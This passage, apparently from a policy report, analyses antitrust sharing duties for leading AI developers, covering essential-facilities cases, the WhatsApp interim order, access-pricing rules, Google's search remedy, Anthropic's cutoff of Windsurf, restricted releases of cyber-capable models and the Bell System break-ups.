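3. the monopolist denies the competitor the use of it;
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

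The court agreed that AT&T had unlawfully refused to connect MCI. But it threw out the jury's damages award, which antitrust law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion, and ordered a new trial on the amount.

### Why American courts pulled back

The next major case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), involved a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands but found it unnecessary to consider the essential-facilities doctrine. It relied on the company's conduct, since a firm that turns down full-price sales to an old partner is probably giving up money to hurt a rival.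 This reasoning is much harder to use for a rival that badly needs a facility but has never had access to it.

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) narrowed the duty further. A 1996 law required Verizon to rent parts of its local telephone network to competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had filled the competitors' orders badly. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It was wary of forced sharing mainly for two reasons. Firms have less reason to build facilities if they must share them or can use a rival's instead. Judges would also have to act as "central planners", setting prices, quantities and other terms, which they are badly suited to do. The Court added that making competitors negotiate could help them collude.

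The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. Verizon, unlike the skiing company, had never chosen to sell the services in question. The Court also said that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to decide whether to, because the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. The four-part test therefore rests only on lower-court decisions.

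The point about judges applies even more strongly to AI than to telephones, because AI prices change much faster. The point about investment is less clear-cut, because forced sharing, like a price cap, would also give companies less reason to race for a decisive lead.

### How the EU went the other way

EU law started out about as strict. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 per cent of the country's daily circulation wanted to use a much larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. Newspapers could also reach readers through shops, kiosks and the post. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even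 for a paper with a circulation like its competitor's, not just for one as small as its own.

*Microsoft* (2007) extended the duty to information. The EU's lower court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical details that competing makers of server software needed to make their products work properly with Windows. In earlier intellectual property cases, courts had asked whether a refusal to share prevented a new product from appearing. The court in *Microsoft* accepted that it could be enough if the refusal held back technical development.

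The larger change came with *Android Auto* (2025). Google had refused to make an Italian app for charging electric cars compatible with its car dashboard system. The Court of Justice said that *Bronner*'s strict conditions apply to infrastructure that a firm built for its own needs. If the firm designed a platform for outsiders to use, refusing access can be abusive even when the outsider could survive without it.

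### The WhatsApp order

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers businesses an interface for exchanging messages with WhatsApp users. AI assistants also began using it, including ChatGPT in December 2024. In October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose assistants other than its own, and in March 2026 it replaced the ban with a fee of 4.9 to 13.2 euro cents per message. For a user who receives ten replies a day, the fee would be €15 to €40 a month, more than the provider of a free assistant could afford.

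On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, which were free of charge, within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last up to three years while the Commission investigates, and it rests on a finding that Meta appears at first sight to have broken the law. It came about six months after the Commission opened the case, which is fast for competition law but twice as long as a three-month lead.

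The order applies a new legal test. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, compared it with 108 earlier decisions and judgments on access. In older cases where a dominant firm cut off an existing customer, the authorities weighed the past supply within the strict test for refusals to supply. Here the Commission used Meta's past openness to set that test aside, so it did not have to show that WhatsApp was indispensable. It also rejected in advance the argument that sharing would discourage investment, because Meta had already decided to build the interface and open it.

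Schrepel found no precedent for the zero price in any Commission order under Article 102. The Commission restored what Meta had charged before the dispute, without finding that zero was a fair fee, and left open what Meta could lawfully charge in the end. This makes sense as a temporary measure, since a free assistant might not survive three years of fees while it waits for a decision. But it also gives the owner of the next platform a reason to charge from the first day, or to keep the platform closed and rely on *Bronner*.

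The order may not last. Meta has challenged it in court (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). A precedent from 2001 also counts against it: the Commission ordered a company to license a structure for pharmaceutical data, and a court suspended the order (Houthoff, *A rare show of force*). According to a legal analysis summarised by PYMNTS, the final case is likely to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable after all, which would undo much of what is new about the order.

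If the reasoning lasts, it could apply to AI developers themselves. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet built that interface for outsiders, just as Meta did. A dominant developer would then find it hard to cut off a customer that competed with it. *Bronner* would still protect a laboratory that had never given outsiders access. American law after *Aspen Skiing* and *Trinko* tends to draw the same distinction, so in both Europe and the United States a leader is safest if it has never sold its best model to anybody.

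### What should access cost?

An owner can evade a duty to share by charging too much, so authorities usually require terms that are fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. Equal treatment alone doesn't achieve much. If Larkfield, the invented company, charges its own applications division the same high price as everyone else, the division's payment stays within Larkfield, but competitors lose the money they pay.

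It is also not obvious what price counts as reasonable. After losing its EU case, Microsoft at first wanted 2.98 per cent of a licensee's revenue from the relevant products for the technical information alone. By October 2007, three and a half years after the original order, it had cut this to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

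One way to set a price is to base it on *forward-looking cost*. Under the 1996 telephone law, the Federal Communications Commission based prices on what it would cost to provide each part of the network with the most efficient technology available, regardless of what the owner had spent. The owners objected that no competitor would build its own network if it could rent theirs so cheaply. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the method and noted that new entrants, by their own figures, had invested $55 billion in their own facilities since 1996.

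The alternative is to compensate the owner for its lost profit. Under a rule associated with the economists Robert Willig and William Baumol, a competitor pays the cost of providing access plus the profit the owner would have earned from the customer it loses. In 1994 the Privy Council in London accepted this rule for New Zealand's telephone network, but the American regulator rejected the rule.

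Suppose Larkfield sells a coding assistant for $20 a month. Running the model costs the company $6 per customer, and the application, including support and marketing, costs another $4. Training an equally good model with today's best methods would add $2 per customer. A competitor wants to build its own assistant on Larkfield's model.

| | Forward-looking cost | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| How to calculate the price | $6 + $2 | $6 + ($20 − $6 − $4) |
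| **Access price** | **$8** | **$16** |
| Break-even price for a competitor whose application costs $3 | $11 | $19 |
| Break-even price for a competitor whose application costs $5 | $13 | $21 |

Under the lost-profit rule, only a competitor with a cheaper application than Larkfield's can undercut it. Nobody wastes money on a worse application, but customers still pay nearly $20, because the rule protects Larkfield's profit from having the only good model. With forward-looking cost, both competitors can enter and the price could fall much lower, but Larkfield earns $8 less on every customer who switches.

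Both rules give odd results when the technology moves as fast as AI does. If better methods halve the cost of training an equivalent model every eight months, the $2 falls to about 70 cents after a year, and Larkfield recovers only about a third of what it needs to cover its training costs. Competitors would have little reason to train their own models. The lost-profit rule can instead set the price too high. If access helped a competitor catch up, Larkfield could argue that it had lost the value of its lead as well as a few subscriptions, and if that lead were close to a decisive advantage, nobody could afford to compensate it.

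### The Google search remedy

In the United States, it is now easier to force a firm to share as a remedy for some other violation than to establish that it had a duty to share. The remedy can cover things the firm was previously free to keep. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly by paying browser developers and phone makers to make Google the default search engine. The payments brought Google more searches, which gave it more data for improving its results. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes Google's chief scientist as saying, "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data."

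The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires it to share two kinds of data with qualified competitors:

- part of its index of the web, including which pages exist, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam;
- the data from users' searches behind two of the systems that help to rank results.

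Competitors pay only the marginal cost, which in Larkfield's case would be $6, and contribute nothing towards training. Google must also supply them with search results for five years. In the first year they can use these for at most 40 per cent of their American queries, and the limit then falls, which gives them a reason to build their own search engines. This is a sensible answer to the concern in *Trinko* that borrowers will never invest.

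Competitors may use the shared data in AI products, but the judgment exempts Google's algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models. The US Department of Justice stresses that Google does not have to hand over data that is mainly a product of engineering. An AI model is almost entirely a product of engineering. A court that applied the same distinction might order an AI leader to share its users' conversations but not the model, though user data does not seem to be the main source of improvement in AI.

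The remedy has also been slow. The judgment guarantees only two deliveries of user data, while the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) argues that competitors need frequent deliveries to keep the data fresh. In May 2026 the judge declined to pause the sharing during Google's appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). According to a status report from the US Department of Justice (2026), the two sides were still discussing in August how to legally protect the staff of the committee that will oversee the sharing.

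Google says in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that forced sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that the judge has created a duty to deal that doesn't correct any violation he found. The government has also appealed, because it wants the payments banned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December, more than six years after the case began. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that the EU has ordered Google to share search data under the Digital Markets Act, and that Google is appealing against that too.

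Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. The search case so far supports their argument.

### Would a leading AI model pass the four-part test?

In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding assistant, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call this a "kill switch" and compare leading models to railways and telephone lines. But Windsurf would have had a weak case under *MCI*.

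The claim fails first on **control by a monopolist**. Ramzanali and Wheeler themselves name three dominant developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models follow closely behind. The bridges in *Terminal Railroad* had 14 owners, but those owners held them jointly, whereas the AI developers compete. Windsurf would have had to persuade a judge that the relevant market was coding work that only Claude could do.

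**The rival must have no reasonable way to duplicate the model.** A start-up cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its own model, but it can buy access from another developer or run an open-weight model. Under *Bronner*, it would have to show that even a company of Anthropic's size could not build an equivalent, which would be hard to argue after xAI's quick rise. A permanently widening lead might eventually meet this condition, but proving it in time would be difficult. A judge who hears that a follower is three months behind will probably conclude that it can duplicate the model by waiting three months.

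**Denial to a competitor.** Windsurf's claim is strongest on this condition, since its product competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Denial would have been harder to prove if Anthropic had offered slower service or a worse price instead of cutting Windsurf off. The condition excludes anyone who depends on the leader without competing with it. The two defence ministries that use Larkfield's drone software are customers, so the doctrine would not help them if Larkfield threatened to stop supplying it.

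Giving a rival access to a model is usually feasible, because developers already serve thousands of companies over the internet. A developer could object that it has too few chips to serve everyone, and sometimes this would be true. A competing laboratory might instead ask for the model's parameters, which would raise much harder questions about safety and theft.

Even a plaintiff who met all four conditions would be relying on a doctrine the Supreme Court has never accepted. Windsurf could have relied on *Aspen Skiing* instead, because Anthropic had previously supplied it with Claude. But it would have had to show that Anthropic gave up sales mainly to harm a competitor. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join OpenAI, and many judges would accept that as an ordinary business reason. In the EU, *Android Auto* would make the claim easier,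 but Windsurf would still have to prove that Anthropic was dominant.

Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a statute that would avoid these difficulties. It would forbid model developers to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or to cut off a customer for competing with them, and it would apply without proof of a monopoly. They note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI, so Europe has no such rule either.

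A law like this would probably have protected Windsurf. It would do much less about a leader that withdrew its best model from every customer, because that leader would be treating them all alike. To address that, legislators would have to add a duty to supply and decide which parts of the system it covered.

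## What would an AI leader have to share?

A duty to supply could cover anything from ordinary customer access to a developer's research notes. The table lists five things a leader might have to share, starting with the one that would affect its lead least.

| What the leader shares | Who gains most | Effect on the lead | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the released model | Makers of applications and their customers | Very small | Misuse, which the developer already has to guard against |
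| Use of the best model | Scientists, security teams, rival developers | Slows its growth | Misuse of abilities that safeguards can't yet control |
| Computing power | Developers with good ideas and few chips | Large while the sharing lasts | Less service for existing customers |
| The trained parameters | Anyone with enough chips to run them | Removes the lead in models until the next one | Theft, and no way to take copies back |
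| Research methods | Rival developers, perhaps foreign ones too | Largest, and lasts for several models | Less reward for research |

Access to the released model mostly protects companies like Windsurf, which build products on a model and don't try to train a better one. Rival developers can learn something by training on the released model's outputs, but anyone with an ordinary account can already collect some of those.

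Access to the best model matters more if the leader is using it to speed up research. In the earlier example of a leader that doubled its pace, a follower that started three months behind was seven and a half months behind after a year. If the follower could use the same model from the start and gained as much from it, the gap would be only a month and a half. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the follower would also need chips for experiments.

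A leader that shares computing power can't use what it gives up. Suppose the leader, Larkfield, has 100,000 chips and its nearest rival has 10,000. If a regulator made Larkfield rent a fifth of its chips to the rival, Larkfield would go from having ten times as many chips as the rival to having less than three times as many. The regulator could end the lease if the rival proved careless. But Larkfield would have to serve fewer customers or do less research, and an official would have to decide which rival deserved the chips.

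A rival that received the trained parameters, or weights, of Larkfield's model would immediately have an equally good model. Larkfield could still run more copies, and its next model would restore its lead. Nobody could reliably take the weights back, and a recipient could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Each recipient is also another target for thieves. If five companies each have a 5 per cent chance of having their copy stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 23 per cent.

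Research methods would help a rival train later models too, so sharing them would narrow the lead for the longest time. They are also the hardest thing to define. Much of the knowledge is probably in researchers' heads, and a reluctant leader could hand over documents that are accurate but of little use. Developers value the details, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show.

The kinds of sharing that would do the most to narrow a lead are usually the hardest to reverse. A regulator could correct a mistaken order to share chips or customer access, but could not undo the disclosure of parameters or methods. This is a good reason to start with access to models, the subject of the main disputes so far.

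### Exclusion without a refusal

Anthropic openly refused access to its models in the Windsurf case. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf got less than a week's notice before it lost almost all its access to three Claude models, although it was willing to keep paying. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited OpenAI's reported plan to buy Windsurf, and said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships. The purchase was still unconfirmed at the time, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). Windsurf's users could still reach Claude through their own accounts, and Windsurf temporarily offered them Google's Gemini at a 25 per cent discount.

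If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it could also have used the application to shut out rival models. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Antitrust Risks in the OpenAI-Windsurf Deal* (2025), the competition researcher Ketan Ahuja warned that OpenAI could use Windsurf to move programmers from Claude to its own models. A rule that only made model developers serve all applications would not prevent this, because it would not require applications to offer rival models.

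A developer that wants to avoid a public dispute can keep selling to a competitor but serve it badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes several ways to do this, including slower answers, more errors, tighter usage limits and missing features. An AI assistant can also send users' tasks to its owner's services even when a competitor's would do them better. Each of these may have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of chips or a safety check. The paper also cites work suggesting that a platform owner may do best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", so that they still add to the platform's appeal.

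In a second paper with the same main title, Besanson (2026) works out when bad service pays. He assumes that one developer sells access to its AI model and also runs an application that competes with its customers' applications. The competing applications are all alike, and users choose by quality and price. An application's quality is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where *q* is the quality of service it gets from the AI model, *e* is its maker's own effort, and α is the share of quality that depends on the AI model. The developer chooses *q* separately for itself and for its competitors, and better service costs it more. It gives competitors worse service than its own application if

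α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the developer gains by attracting users to its own application. It depends on the application's profit margin (*m*) and market share (*S*), and on each competitor's share (*s*). The right side is what the developer loses in access fees when competitors leave. It depends on the access price (*p*), the chance that a competitor is in the market (ρ), and how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η). The difference in service grows as α or *m* rises, and shrinks as *p* or η rises.

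Larkfield's coding assistant, from the earlier example about access prices, shows the trade-off. Larkfield earns $10 a month from each of its own users, after costs. Suppose slower service drives 200,000 users away from a competitor and half of them switch to Larkfield, which then earns an extra $1 million a month. If the access price is $8 a month per user, of which $6 covers running costs, Larkfield loses only $400,000 a month in access fees after costs, so it profits from slowing the competitor's service. At an access price of $16, it would lose $2 million a month and would earn more by serving the competitor well.

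Regulators who want cheap access to the leader's service would have to check its quality as well as set its price, because the lower they set the price, the more the leader gains by degrading the service.

Besanson's assumption of a single supplier makes exclusion look more profitable than it often is. If customers can easily switch developers, a developer that serves them badly loses a lot of revenue, and software that sends requests to several AI models makes switching easier. In a two-period version of Besanson's model, the developer treats customers well until they depend on it, then cuts quality as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to leave. A leader with a large enough lead could cut quality this way without waiting for customers to become dependent, because they would have no equally good AI model to switch to.

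Besanson also gives figures for real companies. He chose several inputs by judgement and presents the results as a rough comparison of risks, not as estimates of how those companies behave. The figures don't seem to follow from his formula. He gives Google a service gap of 0.27, on a scale where perfect service is 1. But the gap can't be larger than the quality Google would choose for itself, which with his inputs is at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08. The direction of each effect is more useful than these numbers. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave its own coding tool better service than competitors that use Claude.

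### What could an auditor look for?

An auditor could send identical requests at the same time through the developer's own application and the access it sells to others. Besanson and Celani would compare typical and slowest response times, error rates and refusals for exceeding a quota. They suggest flagging, for example, a difference of more than 15 per cent in the slowest response times or in refusals if it persists over a seven-day window without a documented reason. The requests compared have to match in region, price tier and type.

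Other signs take longer to appear. Service might get worse after customers have built their products around the model. An assistant might keep choosing its owner's services even when independent tests favour others. If some customers have a better model than the rest, test results should fall into two distinct groups instead of varying gradually.

These comparisons are difficult because a developer's own application may use stored answers, hidden instructions or special tools that outside customers don't have. Some of these are ordinary product features, but others may be the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

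Safety checks can also favour the developer's own products. OpenAI warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review a flagged action, whereas a task sent through the interface for outside developers would stop. The difference may be justified, since an outside application may have nobody available to answer. But a competing coding tool built on Astra would seem less reliable than Codex.

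### Keeping the best model for chosen customers

A leader can also give its competitors good service on a weaker model and offer its best model only to selected customers. Besanson describes this with two numbers: τ, the capability gap between the two models as a share of the better model's capability, and κ, the share of paying customers who can't use the better model. In his model, the developer gains more as either number rises, provided the other is above zero. He expects this advantage to last as long as the developer withholds the better model. With more than one developer, it would last only until another developer released an equally good model.

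His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers with similar models could do severe damage. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so early participants could do a good deal of work for free.

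In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This was a sensible way to protect the public, but it favoured organisations that were already large or widely used. A start-up with a better security product but few customers would probably not have qualified. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to be included, and that selective access also let the developers make money from models they considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

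Besanson would accept such a restriction if the developer published its reason, admitted everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out the technical conditions for a wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these requirements in April, partly because its competitors Google and Microsoft took part. That judgment seems generous, because OpenAI was not among the named launch partners and Anthropic found another 150 suitable organisations within two months.

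κ doesn't help much either. Besanson sets it at 0.95, but with about 50 participants and the more than 300,000 business customers he reports for Anthropic, it would be 0.9998. Admitting four times as many participants would barely change it, so an auditor would have to look at which companies were missing rather than how many.

The US government approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked for a limited release so that the government could test the model's security, and Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called them "trusted partners" but gave no criteria for choosing them. OpenAI said the model had found flaws in the Chromium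 and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. The company also objected to government approval as a long-term practice, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

The broad launch followed 13 days later, after a Commerce Department centre did more testing. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the testing was voluntary and companies did not need permission. Eight weeks after that launch, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards and restricted only Astra's most powerful cyber tools. The more dangerous model therefore had the wider first release, which suggests that access depends heavily on the safeguards in place and what officials allow at the time.

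### Can access be both open and safe?

A rule against discrimination between customers would need an exception for safety, which a dominant firm would be tempted to apply too broadly. A railway can usually carry coal without asking what the buyer will do with it, but an AI developer has to consider how its model might be misused. Finding a software flaw could help a maintainer repair a program or a criminal break into it, and a model that helps with medical research might also help someone make a biological weapon.

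In principle, Besanson would weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the cost of lost competition. Suppose unrestricted access would cause $10 billion of expected damage, and limiting access would prevent 60 per cent of it. The restriction is worthwhile unless the lost competition costs more than $6 billion. But much of the evidence for the $10 billion and the 60 per cent would come from the developer, which profits from the restriction.

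One practical compromise is to sell the model to everyone and block only the dangerous tasks. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. On one test of scientific work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version scored 74.6 per cent and the restricted version 75.3 per cent, so many customers probably lose very little. Blocking only dangerous tasks leaves far fewer people dependent on the developer's permission than withholding the whole model would.

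Giving the public access to a powerful model works only if its safeguards are effective. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. A week later it released Fable 5, with safeguards cautious enough to block some legitimate security work. Three days later, the government sent its export-control letter, apparently because of a way around those safeguards.

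People who need the blocked abilities can apply for vetting. In April, OpenAI began offering verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

- For defensive work, individuals can apply with photo identification and a description of what they do. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
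- Organisations that test defences by attacking them need stronger evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. The target is two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of high demand.
- Teams that test systems such as power grids and bank transfers go through a review in which the US government takes part. This has no target time.

Published criteria and deadlines are a clear improvement on lobbying, but they help users more than competitors. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own security work. The organisation needs separate permission for each product or service it sells, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. A start-up that wanted to compete using the same model would have to describe its product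 to Anthropic and wait for approval. OpenAI also tells users not to enable Daybreak, its programme for defensive security work, in customer-facing applications.

Giving defenders access first is a temporary solution. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the early participants had about that long to prepare. They had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but verifying and repairing these took much longer than finding them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access to by then.

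A head start also needs an end date. Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, keeping competitors away from the original does little to protect anyone. A regulator could require the developer to widen access when a comparable open-weight model appears. If followers were three months behind, most restrictions would be short. But if the lead grew, the restrictions would last longer, just when customers had fewer alternatives.

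The remaining proposal is to let an outside body decide who is eligible for access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run its large cybersecurity projects, but it did not specifically offer to give up decisions about access. The GPT-5.6 release was a poor model for such a body, because officials approved customers individually and without published criteria. Individual approval was manageable for 20 companies but would not be for hundreds of thousands.

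It would be better to separate the safety decision from the commercial one. An outside body would publish its criteria, check applicants and meet a deadline. The developer would then have to serve everyone who passed, including competitors, unless it could show specific evidence of danger. The body would need experts who could test the model themselves, or it would have to take the developer's word for how dangerous the model was. This arrangement suits access to a running model, because the body can withdraw its approval. It would be much riskier for trained parameters, because a wrong decision to share them could not be undone.

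A body run by one government might also favour that country's companies. When the United States began to relax its controls on Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic first restored access for a set of American organisations, even though Project Glasswing had participants in more than 15 countries by then.

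## Could a leader be split up or confined to certain businesses?

A leader that must serve its competitors fairly still competes with them, so it still has a reason to serve them badly. Structural separation removes that reason. For example, a model developer that owns no coding assistant gains nothing by slowing down somebody else's. A breach of separation is also easier to spot than slow or unequal service. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal-treatment rules second best for this purpose, but they would keep those rules alongside separation because a company with no applications of its own can still overcharge the companies it serves or refuse to deal with some of them.

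### Railways, power companies and banks

In the early twentieth century, some American railways owned coal mines and also hauled coal for independent mines. A high freight rate cost such a railway nothing on its own coal, because the money only moved from one part of the company to another. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or had an interest in, apart from timber and supplies for their own use. In 1909 the Supreme Court greatly weakened this ban by ruling that a railway could carry coal for a separate company even if it owned that company's shares. A separation rule is clear only if it defines ownership clearly. An AI law that banned only outright control would not cover stakes like Microsoft's in OpenAI.

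The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 targeted utility groups that had become too complicated to regulate. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. A state could regulate its local power company, but not a distant parent company that sold overpriced services to the local company, whose customers then paid for them. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to reduce each group to a single connected system and closely related businesses. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

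Banking, which Sitaraman counts among the historical public utilities, has a similar rule. A bank that owned a steelmaker could refuse to lend to other steelmakers, or use depositors' money to keep its own in business. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 therefore bars companies that control banks from most other business. It first applied only to owners of two or more banks, but Congress extended it to owners of a single bank in 1970.

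### The 1956 Bell decree

The best evidence on separation comes from the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T. In the 1950s Bell owned 85 per cent of American local telephone facilities and 98 per cent of long-distance ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor.

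In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. The secretary of defense wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T had drafted the letter, according to *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene 1983), an opinion by the federal judge who later oversaw Bell's break-up. The attorney general had already told AT&T's lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

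The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell kept Western Electric and in return agreed to stay out of every business except regulated telecommunications. It also agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force, to almost anyone free of charge. Three years later, a congressional committee called the decree "devoid of merit".

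The committee was right about telephones but too harsh about everything else. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 of the Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners. The comparison patents came from the same years and technology classes and had as many citations before the lawsuit. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on, so more citations suggest more follow-on work. Over the first five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than the comparison patents. The increase was 32 per cent for start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent for large, old companies.

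None of the increase came from telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could use Bell's patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. In other industries, Bell didn't control the customers, and the decree banned it from competing with its licensees. That ban may have encouraged start-ups as much as the free licences did, and the study can't separate the two effects. An order to share an AI leader's research methods could fail in the same way if the leader controlled the software through which most customers reached AI.

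### The 1984 break-up

For decades, the Federal Communications Commission tried to make Bell treat competitors fairly, with some success. A 1968 decision let customers attach other companies' equipment to Bell's lines, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, as Lawrence points out. But in 1982 Bell's local companies still bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric. Two former heads of the bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the Commission had never been able to enforce its rules effectively. According to Greene (1991), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.*, there was also evidence that AT&T found a new way to exclude competitors whenever officials blocked an old one.

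The government sued AT&T again in 1974. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, but this time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, insisted on a break-up. AT&T agreed in January 1982, near the end of a trial with about 350 witnesses. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies. AT&T kept long-distance calls, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The new decree also freed it from the 1956 restrictions, so it could enter the computer business.

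The *Modification of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) required the regional companies to offer every long-distance carrier connections of the same type, quality and price as those they gave AT&T. It also barred them from long-distance service, information services, equipment manufacturing and almost anything else that was not a regulated natural monopoly. A regional company could have a ban lifted by showing there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

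Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 related groups in which it had not. The two sets followed similar trends until 1982 and then diverged. American inventors filed about 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than they would have without the break-up (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent), or 1,065 additional patents a year. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63 per cent of the increase, so much of the gain came from companies that had the skills but had lacked access to the market. By 1986, Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases had fallen to 58 per cent.

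Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's earlier record. That gap equals 24 per cent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But the successors filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a similar comparison group. The estimated loss of 107 patents may be too high. IBM makes up about half of the first weighted average, and the government dropped an antitrust case against IBM on the day of the Bell settlement, which may have encouraged IBM to patent more.

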